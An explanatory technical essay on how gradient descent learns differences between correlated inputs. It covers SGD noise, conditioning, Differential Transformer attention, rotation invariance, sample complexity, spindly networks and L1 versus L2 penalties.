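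Large weights of opposite sign are also common in models fitted to real data, and people don't always want them. Sharma, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability of linear regression models of glassy dynamics*, predicted how far particles move in a simulated liquid from measurements of their surroundings. One set had 276 measurements per particle, many of them strongly correlated. An ordinary linear fit gave weights that oscillated from one measurement to the next, and more data would not remove the oscillation.

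Sharma and colleagues regard these oscillations as a defect because they make it hard to tell which measurements matter. An L2 penalty suppressed some of the oscillations, which helped for their purpose, but it would also shrink a difference that someone wanted the layer to learn.

### Random batches add noise

The calculations so far average the gradient over all the inputs. With SGD's random batches, the weights, averaged over runs, approach the target at the same speed. Individual runs scatter around that average, which can require a lower learning rate. For batches of a single example with normally distributed inputs, formulas in Ziyin, Liu and colleagues (2021), *Strength of Minibatch Noise in SGD*, imply a maximum learning rate of about 0.33 for the running example, so the rate of 0.5 would be too high.

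If the answers contain no noise, the scatter disappears by the end of training. At the weights (1, −0.5), the layer makes no error on any example, so the gradient is zero for every batch. *A Function-Space Approach to the Statistical Mechanics of Learning Dynamics* (2026) separates the randomness due to sampling the inputs, which fades as the errors shrink, from the randomness due to noisy answers, which remains.

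Now suppose each answer contains noise with variance σ². Even when the weights are correct, each example pushes them away by a random amount. Ziyin and colleagues show that, with a small constant learning rate η, the weights end up with a variance of about ησ²/2 divided by the batch size. This variance is the same in every direction.

The difference direction gets as much scatter as the common direction, even though the inputs vary so little along it. For batches of one, each step adds a variance of about η²σ²λ and removes a fraction of about 2ηλ of the existing variance. In the difference direction λ is small, so each random push is small, but its effects last longer. The added and removed variance balance when the variance is ησ²/2, which doesn't depend on λ.

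Reducing the learning rate therefore makes the final weights less noisy but training slower. With σ = 0.5, batches of one and η = 0.01, each weight ends up with a standard deviation of about 0.035, and the difference error takes about 46,000 steps to fall to 1%. With η = 0.001, the standard deviation falls to 0.011 but the number of steps rises to 460,000. Larger batches also reduce the noise without adding steps, but each step takes more computation.

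At the start of training, the layer learns the difference slowly because the weights move slowly in that direction, not because of noise. According to a bound in *Benign Overfitting of Constant-Stepsize SGD for Linear Regression* (2021), the scatter builds up at a speed that also depends on λ. With η = 0.01, it reaches half its final size after about 17 steps in the common direction and about 3,500 in the difference direction, so the difference direction has little scatter early on.

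But noise can make this slow progress hard to see. With η = 0.05 and σ = 0.5, scatter in the common direction adds more than 0.006 to the average loss, while learning the whole difference would reduce the loss by only 0.0056. Someone watching the loss curve could easily conclude that training had finished.

A common compromise is to start with a high learning rate and lower it in stages. *The Step Decay Schedule* (2019) studies this method for linear problems and finds it close to optimal. The slow direction remains a problem, because scatter left over from the first stage also fades slowly. In the example above, after 46,000 steps at η = 0.01, training would need about 190,000 more at 0.001 to bring the variance within a fifth of its new level. The total is still about half the number of steps needed at 0.001 from the start.

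### A layer that had to learn a second difference

In *Failures of Deep Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) trained a linear layer on a task that requires subtracting highly correlated inputs. Each example was a curve made of straight segments, given as its heights at 100 evenly spaced points. The slope changed at three random points, each time by a random amount between −1 and 1. The layer had to output the change in slope at every point, which is zero almost everywhere.

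The change in slope is a difference between two differences. If f(t) is the height at point t, it equals

[f(t+1) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t−1)] = f(t−1) − 2·f(t) + f(t+1).

Applying the weights [1, −2, 1] to three neighbouring heights gives the change in slope. For heights of 4, 6 and 5, the slope goes from 2 to −1, and the weights give 4 − 12 + 5 = −3. The layer can therefore solve the task exactly by applying these weights to every group of three neighbouring heights.

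A dense layer for this task has 100 inputs, 100 outputs and 10,000 weights. The problem is convex and an exact solution exists, yet Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues found that SGD converged very slowly. They plotted the results after 500, 10,000 and 50,000 steps, and the layer made significant errors at the corners of the curves, the only places where the correct output isn't zero.

They then tried a convolutional layer, which applies the same three weights at every point, first with the original heights and then with whitened inputs. The table shows how the condition number grows with the number of points n, and gives its approximate value for these curves when n = 100.

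| Design | Weights | Growth with n | Value at n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense layer | 10,000 | n^3.5 or faster | 130 million |
| Convolution | 3 | n^3 | 1.5 million |
| Convolution with whitened inputs | 3 | none | 1 |

For the dense layer, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that the average weights stay far from the solution until the number of steps is at least half the condition number. For n = 100, that is about 65 million steps. Using all the data at every step would not help, because the bound also applies to ordinary gradient descent.

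The running example shows that weights can be far from the solution without affecting the predictions much. The slow directions matter far more in this task because changes in slope at different points are uncorrelated and equally large on average, so the target varies equally in all 100 directions, including the slow ones. With η = 1/λmax, the factor 1 − ηλ implies that 50,000 steps of gradient descent would halve the error in only 10 of the 100 directions.

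The n^3 figure for the convolution comes from the ratio of the output variances along two directions in weight space. The weights [1, 1, 1] add up three neighbouring heights, and the variance of this sum is of order n² because the curves can rise or fall by an amount proportional to their length. The weights [1, −2, 1] give zero except at the few corners, so their output has variance of order 1/n. The correct weights lie almost entirely in this second direction, which is the slow one to learn, so the layer can't gain much by learning the fast one first.

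Training the convolution was faster than training the dense layer, but the convolution can also express fewer functions and has the right structure built in, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of conditioning. Comparing the layer with and without whitened inputs is cleaner, since both versions have three weights and can compute the same functions. With whitened inputs, the layer quickly became extremely accurate when trained for 500 steps with batches of 10 and a learning rate of 0.99.

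Whitening was easy here because the convolution takes only three heights at a time, so whitening its input needed only a 3 × 3 matrix. Whitening the dense layer's input would need a 100 × 100 matrix, which takes more data to estimate and more computation to invert.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also tried a deeper network, an autoencoder, which compresses its input into a few numbers and then tries to reconstruct it. One three-layer network reduced each curve to six numbers, enough to record the positions and sizes of the three changes in slope, and another was trained to rebuild the curve from them. The autoencoder also failed to reproduce the corners accurately.

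This is weak evidence about depth, because the autoencoder had a different task from the single layer, and the paper shows only example curves for it, not error figures. But extra layers help in some linear problems. *The critical slowing down in training diffusion models* (2026) compares one linear layer with two in a simple diffusion model, a system that learns to generate data by removing noise. Both can express the same functions, but gradient descent converged markedly faster with two layers.

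## Is it hard for two sets of weights to become negatives of each other?

A layer that computes a plain difference needs two weights, or two blocks of weights, of equal size and opposite sign. *Differential Transformer V2* (Ye, Dong and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) suggests that training may have trouble reaching such exact opposites, and builds subtraction into language models directly. For a linear layer, the suggestion looks wrong. If two inputs share a strong signal, gradient descent makes their weights cancel almost at once, then takes a long time to make the weights large enough. The suggestion concerns attention, a part of language models that is harder to analyse, but in one small experiment ordinary attention learned opposite weights early in training.

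### Attention heads and the output projection

Most language models are Transformers, networks that represent text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), with one vector per token. An attention head passes information between tokens. It multiplies each token's vector by trained weights to get three shorter vectors, called the query, the key and the value. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key gives a score, and softmax turns each token's scores into positive weights that add up to 1. For each token, the head outputs the weighted average of the values. The output for all tokens is AV, where A is the table of softmax weights (the attention map) and V is the table of values.

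A layer runs many heads side by side, stacks their outputs into one long vector and multiplies it by a table of weights called the output projection, W_O. This is a dense layer without a constant. Its weights split into one block per head, so the layer's output is

W_O(1)·head 1 + W_O(2)·head 2 + …

Softmax never produces a negative weight, so a single head can only average. A standard Transformer can subtract through W_O, whose blocks can have either sign.

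### Subtracting one attention map from another

*Differential Transformer* (2024), the original version of the design, or V1, moves the subtraction inside the head. Each head has two sets of queries and keys, which give two maps, and a single set of values:

(softmax(Q1·K1ᵀ/√d) − λ·softmax(Q2·K2ᵀ/√d))·V.

Here d is the length of each query and key, and λ is a trained number that sets how much of the second map to subtract. Suppose that, for three tokens, the first map is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the second is (0.1, 0.5, 0.4) and λ is 0.5. Subtracting half of the second map from the first gives (0.45, 0.05, 0). Both maps had weight on the last two tokens, and the subtraction removed nearly all of it. The paper compares this to noise-cancelling headphones, with attention to irrelevant text as the noise.

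V1 starts λ at 0.2 in the first layer and closer to 0.8 in deep layers. It also normalises each head's output, rescaling it to a standard size. To keep the number of weights the same as in a standard Transformer, V1 has half as many heads, with values twice as long.

V1 did better than a standard model of the same size. Curves fitted to models of 830 million to 13.1 billion weights imply that a V1 model with 6.8 billion weights matches a standard one with 11 billion. A V1 model with about 3 billion weights needed 160 billion tokens of training text to reach the same loss as the standard model did with 251 billion. In a retrieval test, the text contained six city-number pairs and the model had to give the numbers for two of the cities. V1 was right 85% of the time, compared with 55% for the standard model.

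The paper also varied the design at 1.4 billion weights. The loss here measures how badly the model predicts the next token.

| Model | Heads | Loss on held-out text |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 16 | 3.087 |
| Standard, longer values | 8 | 3.088 |
| Standard, longer values, normalised | 8 | 3.086 |
| V1 | 8 | 3.062 |
| V1, λ starting at 0.8 in every layer | 8 | 3.065 |
| V1, λ starting at 0.5 in every layer | 8 | 3.066 |
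| V1 without normalisation | 8 | 3.122 |

Neither normalisation nor the change in head size helped the standard model, so the paper attributes the gain of 0.025 to the subtraction. But models of equal size can't always compute the same functions. A V1 head applies two maps to values of double length, so copying it takes four standard heads, one for each pairing of a map with half of the values. Copying eight V1 heads would therefore take 32 standard heads, and the standard model had 16. The gain may come from functions that the standard layer had too few heads to compute, in which case it isn't evidence about the difficulty of training.

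### A standard layer with twice the heads can do the same

V2 makes the comparison cleaner. It uses grouped-query attention, a common design in which several heads have their own queries but share keys and values. If the standard layer has h heads, V2 has 2h, paired within these groups, and subtracts one head's output from the other's in each pair. That leaves h outputs, so W_O stays the same size.

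Now take a standard layer that also has 2h heads, and suppose that training arrives at W_O(2i+1) = −W_O(2i) for each pair. The pair then contributes

W_O(2i)·head 2i − W_O(2i)·head 2i+1 = W_O(2i)·(head 2i − head 2i+1).

Both heads average the same values V, so the bracket equals the difference between their two maps, multiplied by V. This is the same block identity as for sentence vectors, with heads in place of sentences. The heads must share values, because otherwise attention that both maps gave to the same token would not cancel. To subtract only a fraction λ, the second block must be −λ times the first.

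Ye and colleagues offer two assumptions about whether training finds this solution. One is that it rarely does, because two sets of weights would have to converge to exact negatives of each other. The other is that standard models can and do learn it, in which case building it in saves weights. With grouped-query attention, most of the weights in an attention layer are in the query table and W_O. A standard layer with 2h heads needs both at double size, whereas V2 doubles only the query table. V2 therefore needs three units of weights instead of four, and the designers could use the saving of about a quarter elsewhere in the model.

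The two assumptions lead to different predictions about ordinary models, but the V2 post does not check them against the output weights of any ordinary model.

### What the V2 results can and cannot settle

V2 also computes a new λ for every token and head, whereas V1 has one per layer, and a sigmoid keeps V2's λ between 0 and 1. V2 drops the normalisation, which had caused trouble in large runs. A head that spreads its attention evenly over 8,192 tokens outputs a vector about 1/√8192 times the usual size, so normalisation multiplies it by about 90 and the gradients become very large.

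Ye and colleagues trained V2 models on trillions of tokens, including one with 30 billion weights that uses about 3 billion for any token. After one trillion tokens, V2's loss was 0.02 to 0.03 lower than the standard Transformer's, and training had fewer spikes. They also tried four variants, which all had a higher loss than V2, though the post gives no figures for them.

| Variant | Stability of training |
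|---|---|
| Subtract heads that do not share keys and values | Many more spikes than V2 |
| Plain subtraction, without λ | Similar to V2 |
| λ without the sigmoid, so with no upper limit | Worse than V2, better than with unshared values |
| Standard Transformer with 1.5h heads | Not stated |

The standard Transformer with 1.5h heads has the same number of attention weights as V2, so comparing the two is a fair way to test whether V2 uses its weights well. The comparison doesn't test well whether opposites are hard to learn, because 1.5h heads can form only 0.75h pairs, while V2 has h. That would require a comparison with a standard Transformer of 2h heads, which can form all h pairs, but this comparison is missing.

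Even that model could not copy V2 exactly, because its output weights are fixed after training and V2's λ changes from token to token. A head could roughly imitate a smaller λ by putting some of its attention on a token whose value is close to zero. A standard model with 2h heads can exactly represent the variant without λ, but the post compares that variant only with V2. If the variant was also worse than the standard Transformer, V2's advantage comes from the changing λ and not from subtraction itself.

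These were interim results from unfinished runs. Ye and colleagues planned a more formal report, but none seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

Independent evidence on V1 is mixed. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, trained 19 modified Transformers with 1.2 billion weights on 23 billion tokens each. Their version of V1 averaged 47.8% on 12 tests, against 48.3% for the standard model. Three runs of the standard model had a standard deviation of 0.2 points, so the drop looks larger than chance, but it is not significant after correcting for 19 comparisons. They trained V1 only once. They also halved the usual length of the queries and keys, which the original V1 does not do, so I would not read this as a failed replication.

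### In a linear layer, cancellation is the fast part

The difficulty of reaching exact opposites can be worked out for a linear layer with two inputs. What follows is a calculation, and nobody measured it in a trained language model. Let m be the average of the two inputs, (x1 + x2)/2, which is the signal they share. Any weighted sum splits into a shared part and a difference part:

w1·x1 + w2·x2 = (w1 + w2)·m + ½(w1 − w2)·(x1 − x2).

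Suppose the target is x1 − x2, so the right weights are (1, −1). If w1 + w2 equals ε instead of 0, the output contains an unwanted term ε·m, where m is the mean of the two inputs. When the inputs have equal variance, this term adds ε² times the variance of m to the mean squared error, so the same mismatch causes more error when the shared signal is stronger.

In the running example, the inputs have a correlation of 0.99, so m has a variance of 0.995 and the difference has a variance of 0.02. A mismatch of 0.1 adds about 0.01 to the mean squared error. The weights (0.9, −0.9), which are exact negatives but 10% too small, add only 0.0002, so the loss penalises the mismatch about 50 times as heavily.

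Gradient descent corrects the two faults at different speeds because it learns fastest in the directions where the inputs vary most. In the table, training starts from weights with the same sign, (0.3, 0.1), with a learning rate of 0.5.

| Steps | w1 | w2 | w1 + w2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0.106 | −0.104 | 0.002 |
| 2 | 0.109 | −0.109 | 0.00001 |
| 10 | 0.144 | −0.144 | below 10⁻²⁰ |
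| 500 | 0.927 | −0.927 | below 10⁻²⁰ |

After two steps the two sets of weights are practically negatives of each other, but they take about 900 steps to get within 1% of the right size. If they started at zero, they would be exact negatives at every step, because the target doesn't depend on what the two inputs share, so nothing pushes both sets of weights the same way.

If the shared signal is ten times larger and the difference is unchanged, the same mismatch between the weights adds a hundred times as much to the loss. This requires a lower learning rate, which makes the weights about a hundred times slower to reach their full size. Someone who stopped training early would find that the network had learned the difference poorly, and might blame the difficulty of making the weights exact opposites when they were already opposite but too small. If the shared signal is weak, training does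 little to make the weights cancel it, but an imperfect match also adds little error.

When the answers are noisy, SGD leaves some scatter in the weights, so the two sets don't become exact negatives of each other. In the earlier noisy example, with a learning rate of 0.01, this mismatch raises the mean squared error by only about 1%. Having thousands of weights in W_O instead of two also makes little difference. With a squared-error loss, each output of a linear layer learns its own row of weights independently, so a thousand rows can learn to cancel in the same time as one.

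### In attention, the heads must also learn what to subtract

The calculation treats the inputs to W_O as fixed, but they are the outputs of heads that are also training. At the start, small random weights give scores near zero, so softmax spreads attention almost evenly. Two heads with shared values then output nearly the same vector. Consistent with this, the outputs of the V2 variant without λ were far too small at the start of training.

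Subtracting one attention map from another is useless if the two are nearly identical. For subtraction to help, one head has to pick out the relevant tokens along with some background, and the other has to pick out the background alone. The gradient trains the second head to do this only if its output block already has the opposite sign from the first head's, and the opposite sign helps only if the second head already picks out the background. This could keep training near its starting point for a long time. It seems to me the best argument that standard models have trouble learning subtraction, though the difficulty would be in coordinating two heads, not in getting weights to cancel.

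He, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified*, give an example in which the weights of attention heads do become negatives of each other. They trained one layer of ordinary softmax attention, starting from random weights. Each sequence held 40 examples, each pairing five input numbers with an answer, which was a weighted sum of the inputs plus a little noise. The weights in the sum changed from one sequence to the next, so the layer had to predict the answer for a new input from the examples in the same sequence.

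After training, two numbers described each head. The first, ω, set how the attention depended on the similarity between the new input and each example, and the second, μ, multiplied the head's output. In a layer with two heads, one head had an ω of about 0.13 and a μ of about 3.5, and the other had about −0.13 and −3.5. One head averaged the answers of examples that resembled the new input, the other averaged the answers of examples that pointed the opposite way, and the layer subtracted the second average from the first. Nothing in the design required the heads to take opposite values. The layer with two heads predicted better than a layer with one.

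The analysis by He and colleagues explains both halves of the result. Early in training, each step moves a head's ω in the direction of its μ and its μ in the direction of its ω, so the two take the same sign and grow together. Here the mutual dependence helps the heads to specialise. Their approximate formula for the loss also contains the term

((1 + σ²)/L)·(μ1 + μ2 + …)²,

where L is the number of examples and σ² is the variance of the noise. With L = 40 and σ² = 0.1, the factor in front is 0.0275. That is the variance of the average answer in a sequence, which is what every head outputs when its attention is nearly even. So the term is the ε² cost again, with the average answer as the shared signal. As in the linear layer, cancellation came early, while the size of the output weights kept growing until training converged.

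With four heads, one ended up positive, two negative, and the last near zero. The output weights of the two negative heads together cancelled that of the positive head, so a standard model needs only a group of heads whose output weights add up to about zero, not matched pairs.

The task was unusually favourable to opposite heads. It is symmetrical, so a head that attends to opposites is as informative as one that attends to matches, and every head learned to read the answers. He and colleagues used Adam for these runs and report that the choice of optimiser made little difference. But a single layer with five inputs is much simpler than a language model, so the experiment refutes only the general claim that optimisation cannot find opposite heads.

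The most useful weights may not be exact opposites. *Learning to Solve Compositional Geometry Routing Problems* (2026) uses differential attention to plan routes, and lists the trained values of λ, which scales the second attention map before it is subtracted from the first, for eight heads. The values started at 0.5 and finished between 0.22 and 1.04, with a mean of 0.45, and most heads subtracted less than half of the second map. To copy these heads, a standard layer would need blocks of weights that point in opposite directions but differ in size.

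Strict pairing also seems unnecessary in language models. *Grouped Differential Attention* (2025), from Motif Technologies, tested models with about 0.9 billion weights in which several heads shared one subtracted head. Compared with strict pairs, average scores changed by −0.3% with two heads per subtracted head, +0.9% with three, −0.1% with five and −2.0% with eleven. Each ratio had only one run, so the small changes may be noise.

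### Other explanations for the gains

Kong, Jang and Kwak (2025), in *Understanding Differential Transformer Unchains Pretrained Self-Attentions*, trained their own V1 model to find out why it works. The model gave negative weight to a substantial fraction of tokens. Its attention maps were less sparse than standard ones in most layers, which counts against the idea that subtraction mainly sets irrelevant tokens to zero. They suggest that negative weights let a head mark a token as misleading, where a standard head can only ignore it. The V1 heads also duplicated each other less and contributed more evenly to the output.

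Their third finding is that the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the loss, had far fewer negative eigenvalues for V1 than for the standard Transformer. Negative eigenvalues mark directions in which the loss curves downwards. Having many of them means that the loss is far from convex, which can slow training down. V1 lost most of this advantage when they kept λ fixed, and its training became less stable.

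If the only difficulty were making weights opposite, a fixed λ should help about as much as a trained one, because both build in the opposition. A trained λ also lets a single number change the amount of subtraction across a whole layer, while a standard Transformer would have to adjust every weight in a block of W_O. This explanation is also about optimisation, but it differs from Ye and colleagues'.

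Kong and colleagues also added subtraction to standard models that were already trained. Their method, DEX, replaces an attention head's output O with O − λ·f(O), where f is a trained linear projection. The output matrix W_O is also linear and could absorb this change, so DEX doesn't expand the set of functions the model can compute. On a Llama model with 3 billion weights, DEX raised the average score on 11 tests from 60.2 to 64.2, while the best of six other ways of training on the same data reached 61.9.

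DEX's advantage comes from one test, so it isn't strong evidence that explicit subtraction helps training. On WSC, which asks what a pronoun refers to, DEX scored 63.5, one other method scored 45.2, and the rest scored between 36.5 and 40.4. Without WSC, DEX averages 64.3 and LoRA, a standard fine-tuning method, averages 64.4.

Peng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Explicit Multi-head Attention for Inter-head Interaction in Large Language Models* that subtraction by itself achieves nothing. Without normalisation, V1 only recombines the heads linearly before another linear step, and they expect training to turn such a layer back into standard attention. They reason that one gradient step on two weight tables that are multiplied together changes their product by a small amount, much as a step on a single table would.

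I don't think this follows, because the small change may differ between the two designs. Suppose a weight w is the product a·b, and g is the gradient with respect to w. A step on w changes it by −ηg, while a step on a and b changes w by about −ηg(a² + b²). With a = b = 0.1, the second change is a fiftieth of the first. Two designs that compute the same functions can therefore train differently. Mou and colleagues proposed the same explanation for their result on sentence pairs.

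The experiments only partly fit the argument. Peng and colleagues trained models with about a billion weights on 500 billion tokens, and found that, without normalisation, their own way of mixing heads behaved almost exactly like the standard Transformer. V1 with normalisation did slightly better than the standard model, averaging 46.4% against 45.9% on six tests. But they also describe V1 without normalisation as nearly identical to standard attention, citing the original paper. That paper's figures show it to be clearly worse, at 3.122 against 3.087, whereas a model that had turned back into standard attention would have matched it.

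V2 has a lower loss than the standard Transformer even without normalisation. This is not quite a counterexample to the argument, because a λ that depends on the token is a nonlinear step. The argument does cover the V2 variant without λ.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

A decisive test would compare two Transformers with 2h heads, in which the heads of each pair share keys and values. The models would be identical except that one, the constrained model, would keep W_O(2i+1) = −W_O(2i) throughout training. The standard model can compute everything the constrained one can, so if the constrained one reached a lower training loss, the cause would have to be how the two train. Each model would need its own tuned learning rate and several random starts. Both would have to be trained without an L2 penalty, because it would count the weights for the same subtraction twice in the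 standard model but only once in the constrained one.

A third model would start with opposite blocks and then let them change independently during training. If training has difficulty finding opposite blocks, both this model and the forced one should beat the standard model. If standard models already learn to subtract, all three should do about equally well, and the standard model's blocks should be close to opposite. By Peng and colleagues' argument, the losses should also be equal, but the forced model should improve once it has normalisation. Their argument does not require the standard model's blocks to be opposite. Adding a trained λ to the forced model would test Kong and colleagues' explanation, and letting λ vary by token would show how much of V2's gain comes from functions that a standard layer cannot compute.

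Part of this can be checked without any training. Open models such as Llama 3 use grouped-query attention, so anyone can compare the output blocks of heads that share values. For blocks of 128 by 2,048 weights, the cosine similarity of two unrelated blocks typically has a magnitude of about 0.002, and exact opposites have a similarity of −1, so even a value of −0.1 would stand out. The check should cover sums over a whole group as well as pairs, because the four heads in the regression experiment cancelled only as a group.

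## How many examples are needed to pick out two inputs among many?

When only two of 100 inputs matter, three examples can contain enough information to identify them. A network with a dense first layer may still need about 100 examples, as many as there are inputs. With fewer, it can fit every training example exactly and still predict the difference poorly on new data. More training steps would not help, because the training error is already zero.

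### Training can only combine the inputs in its examples

Each step of gradient descent changes a linear layer's weights by a weighted sum of the training inputs. If the weights start at zero, they therefore stay in the span of the training inputs, which is the set of all such sums. With 50 examples and 100 weights, the span has at most 50 dimensions, so gradient descent cannot reach most settings of the weights.

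Many weight settings fit 50 examples exactly, but only one lies in the span of the training inputs. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) proves that this setting, w, is the minimum-norm solution, the one with the smallest sum of squared weights. Any other solution is w + v, where v adds nothing to the output on any training example. So v is perpendicular to every training input, and therefore to w, which is a weighted sum of them. By Pythagoras' theorem, the sum of squares for w + v is the sum for w plus the sum for v, so it is larger.

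The earlier example in which x2 always equalled x1 is a small case of this. The training inputs spanned only multiples of (1, 1), and training reached the weights (0.25, 0.25). Their squares sum to 0.125, compared with 1.25 for the weights (1, −0.5).

Weights that don't start at zero may have a part outside the span, and training never changes that part. *On the Role of Initialization on the Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Networks* (2024) shows that gradient descent reaches the minimum-norm solution if it starts inside the span and converges.

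### A difference among 100 inputs

Suppose a linear layer has 100 independent inputs, each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The target is x1 − x2, without noise, and there are 50 training examples. Gradient descent starting from zero weights fits these examples quickly. The formula of Le Cun and colleagues gives a condition number of about 34 within the span of the training inputs, so even the slowest-shrinking part of the error there falls to 1% of its initial size in about 150 steps.

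The right weights are (1, −1, 0, …, 0), and training finds the part of them that lies in the span. The span covers a random half of the 100 dimensions, so on average it captures half of their sum of squares.

| | Right weights | Typical learned weights |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| x2 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Each of the other 98 inputs | 0 | 0.07 or −0.07 |
| Sum of squares | 2 | 1 |
| Average squared error on new data | 0 | 1 |

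The target has a variance of 2, so the layer fails to account for half of it. The layer subtracts x2 from x1, but the two weights are only half the right size, and the irrelevant inputs add noise to the output. Each fault causes about half of the error. Doubling all the weights would correct the first fault but worsen the second, and the error would rise to 2, no better than always outputting zero.

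With k examples and d inputs, the layer misses a fraction 1 − k/d of the variance on average. For 100 inputs, it misses 90% with 10 examples, 10% with 90 and nothing with 100. Random starting weights increase the loss. PyTorch's default for 100 inputs draws each weight uniformly between −0.1 and 0.1, which would raise the loss with 50 examples from 50% of the variance to about 58%.

Three examples are enough to identify the two inputs. Any pair of inputs can fit two examples exactly, but only x1 and x2 can fit three, so a program that tried all 4,950 pairs would find the right weights. Gradient descent misses those weights because its inductive bias favours small weights spread over many inputs.

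### Why a dense layer treats all directions alike

A learner is rotation invariant if applying the same rotation to the training and test examples doesn't change its predictions. A rotation usually mixes inputs. For example, rotating the first two axes by 45° replaces x1 and x2 with (x1 − x2)/√2 and (x1 + x2)/√2.

A network trained by gradient descent is rotation invariant if its first layer is dense and the distribution of its starting weights is the same in every direction. Starting weights of zero meet this condition, and so do independent normal weights with equal variance. PyTorch's default weights meet it only approximately.

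To see why, suppose we rotate all the inputs and the first layer's starting weights together. This doesn't change the dot product of weights and input that each unit in that layer computes, so the later layers receive the same numbers and the network makes the same errors. The gradient for each unit in the first layer is the input multiplied by a number that depends only on these unchanged quantities, so the training step rotates with the input. After the step, the first layer's weights are a rotated copy of what they would have been without the rotation, and the same is true after every later step. Rotating the starting weights makes no difference on average, because the rotated weights were just as likely as the originals.

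This argument holds for any number of later layers, whatever they compute. Replacing x1 and x2 with their scaled sum and difference did not help the single layer in the running example, so it would not improve a deeper network's predictions either, even though the target x1 − x2 would then depend on a single input. Supplying the difference as an additional input can help because it is not a rotation.

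If the inputs are independent and normal, as in the worked case, a rotation-invariant learner also does equally well on all linear targets whose weights have the same sum of squares. It therefore needs as many examples for x1 − x2 as for a target that depends on all 100 inputs.

### A bound for every network with a dense first layer

Warmuth, Kotłowski and Amid proved how much this limits learning in *A case where a spindly two-layer linear network decisively outperforms any neural network* (2021). Their examples are the rows of a Hadamard matrix, a square table of 1s and −1s in which any two rows are perpendicular. With four inputs, the rows are (1, 1, 1, 1), (1, −1, 1, −1), (1, 1, −1, −1) and (1, −1, −1, 1). The target is one of the inputs other than the first, which is always 1.

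Any rotation-invariant learner trained on k of the d rows, chosen at random, has an expected squared loss of at least 1 − k/(d − 1). Always answering 0 gives a loss of 1. For 128 inputs and 64 examples, the bound is 0.496. This is an average over all 128 rows, including the 64 training examples, where the loss can be zero. A network that fits those exactly has an expected loss of at least 0.99 on the other 64 rows, barely better than always answering 0.

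The proof starts by rotating the inputs. Because the rows are perpendicular and equally long, some rotation turns them into vectors with a single nonzero entry, each in a different position. The rotation doesn't change the learner's predictions, but each input now only identifies its own row. The answers come in random order, so the seen rows don't help the learner predict which unseen rows have the answer 1.

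The only clue to the unseen answers is that the target column contains equally many 1s and −1s, so the best prediction for every unseen row is the average of the answers that are left. With four rows, two of them seen, the two seen answers are equal with probability 1/3. The other two must then both be the opposite, and the loss is zero. Otherwise one 1 and one −1 remain, the best prediction is 0, and the loss averaged over all four rows is 0.5. The expected loss is therefore 2/3 of 0.5, or 1/3, which equals 1 − 2/3.

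A method that examines the inputs one at a time needs far fewer examples. Each example rules out about half of the inputs that still match the answers, so about ten examples are usually enough to identify the right input out of 128.

The theorem is about a single input, but the proof also works for the difference between two inputs if neither input is constant. The answers are 2 for a quarter of the rows, −2 for another quarter and 0 for the rest. They still average to zero, so the best prediction is again the average of what is left, and the learner still misses at least a fraction 1 − k/(d − 1) of the variance.

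Warmuth and colleagues also prove a bound for independent normal inputs that applies directly to x1 − x2. For any linear target with d inputs and k training examples, the loss averaged over d examples, including the k used for training, is at least (1 − k/d)² of the target's variance. With 100 inputs and 50 training examples, this bound is 25%. The linear layer in the worked case has exactly this loss, averaging 0% on the 50 training examples and 50% on the other 50. Under these conditions, adding layers after a dense first layer cannot reduce the loss below the bound.

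### Spindly networks

In the same paper, Warmuth and colleagues describe a network that avoids the bound. They call it "spindly" because each input has its own thin chain of two connections to the output. In the simplest version both connections have the same weight u, so the input's overall weight is w = u². If g is the gradient for w, a step of gradient descent on u gives

u ← u·(1 − 2ηg), so w ← w·(1 − 2ηg)².

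The step multiplies w by a factor, whereas ordinary gradient descent adds or subtracts an amount. Large weights therefore change quickly and small ones hardly change. The update depends on the size of each individual weight, so the network is not rotation invariant.

This simplest version can't compute x1 − x2, because x2 needs a negative weight and a square is never negative. In a two-sided version, each weight is u² − v², where u and v start small and equal. Each weight then starts at zero and can become positive or negative.

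In the worked case with 50 examples, the first gradient has a size of about 1 for x1 and x2, and typically 0.2 for an irrelevant input, which correlates with the target only by chance. Suppose these gradients stay constant. In an ordinary layer, a typical irrelevant weight reaches 0.2 by the time the weight on x1 reaches 1. In the two-sided network, the weight on each input is u² − v². Suppose both squares start at 0.01 for every input. When u² for x1 reaches 1, the larger square for a typical irrelevant input is only about 0.025 and the smaller one about 0.004, so the weight on that input is about 0.02 in size.

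This also suggests why the number of examples depends on log d. Chance gradients shrink in proportion to 1/√k as the number of examples k grows, and the largest of d such gradients is about √(2·log d) times the typical one. To keep the largest well below the gradient for a relevant input, k has to grow in proportion to log d. The natural logarithm of 100 is 4.6 and that of a million is 13.8, so going from 100 inputs to a million requires only about three times as many examples.

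When the target equals one input, Warmuth and colleagues cite an upper bound of about (log d)/k on the spindly network's expected loss. The bound requires inputs between 0 and 1, but in their experiments the network also learned quickly with inputs of 1 and −1.

### L1 penalties

An L1 penalty, which adds the sum of the weights' absolute values to the loss, has a similar effect. In the worked case, that sum is 2 for the right weights and about 6.5 for the minimum-norm solution, mostly from the 98 irrelevant inputs, so the penalty favours the right weights. An L2 penalty leaves the learner rotation invariant and favours the minimum-norm solution, whose squared weights sum to 1, compared with 2 for the right weights.

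*Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance* (Ng, 2004) compares L1 and L2 penalties for logistic regression, which predicts the probability of a yes-or-no answer from a weighted sum of the inputs. With an L1 penalty, the number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of the number of inputs, if a few inputs are enough to predict well. For any rotation-invariant learner, Ng constructs a problem where only one input is relevant, but the number of examples the learner needs is at least proportional to the number of inputs.

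Ng also ran experiments with 100 examples and up to 1,000 inputs, of which either one or three mattered. With an L1 penalty, the error stayed low even with 1,000 inputs, but with an L2 penalty it approached 50%, the error rate of random guessing. The three relevant weights were all positive, but the inputs were distributed symmetrically around zero, so making one weight negative would not have changed the difficulty.

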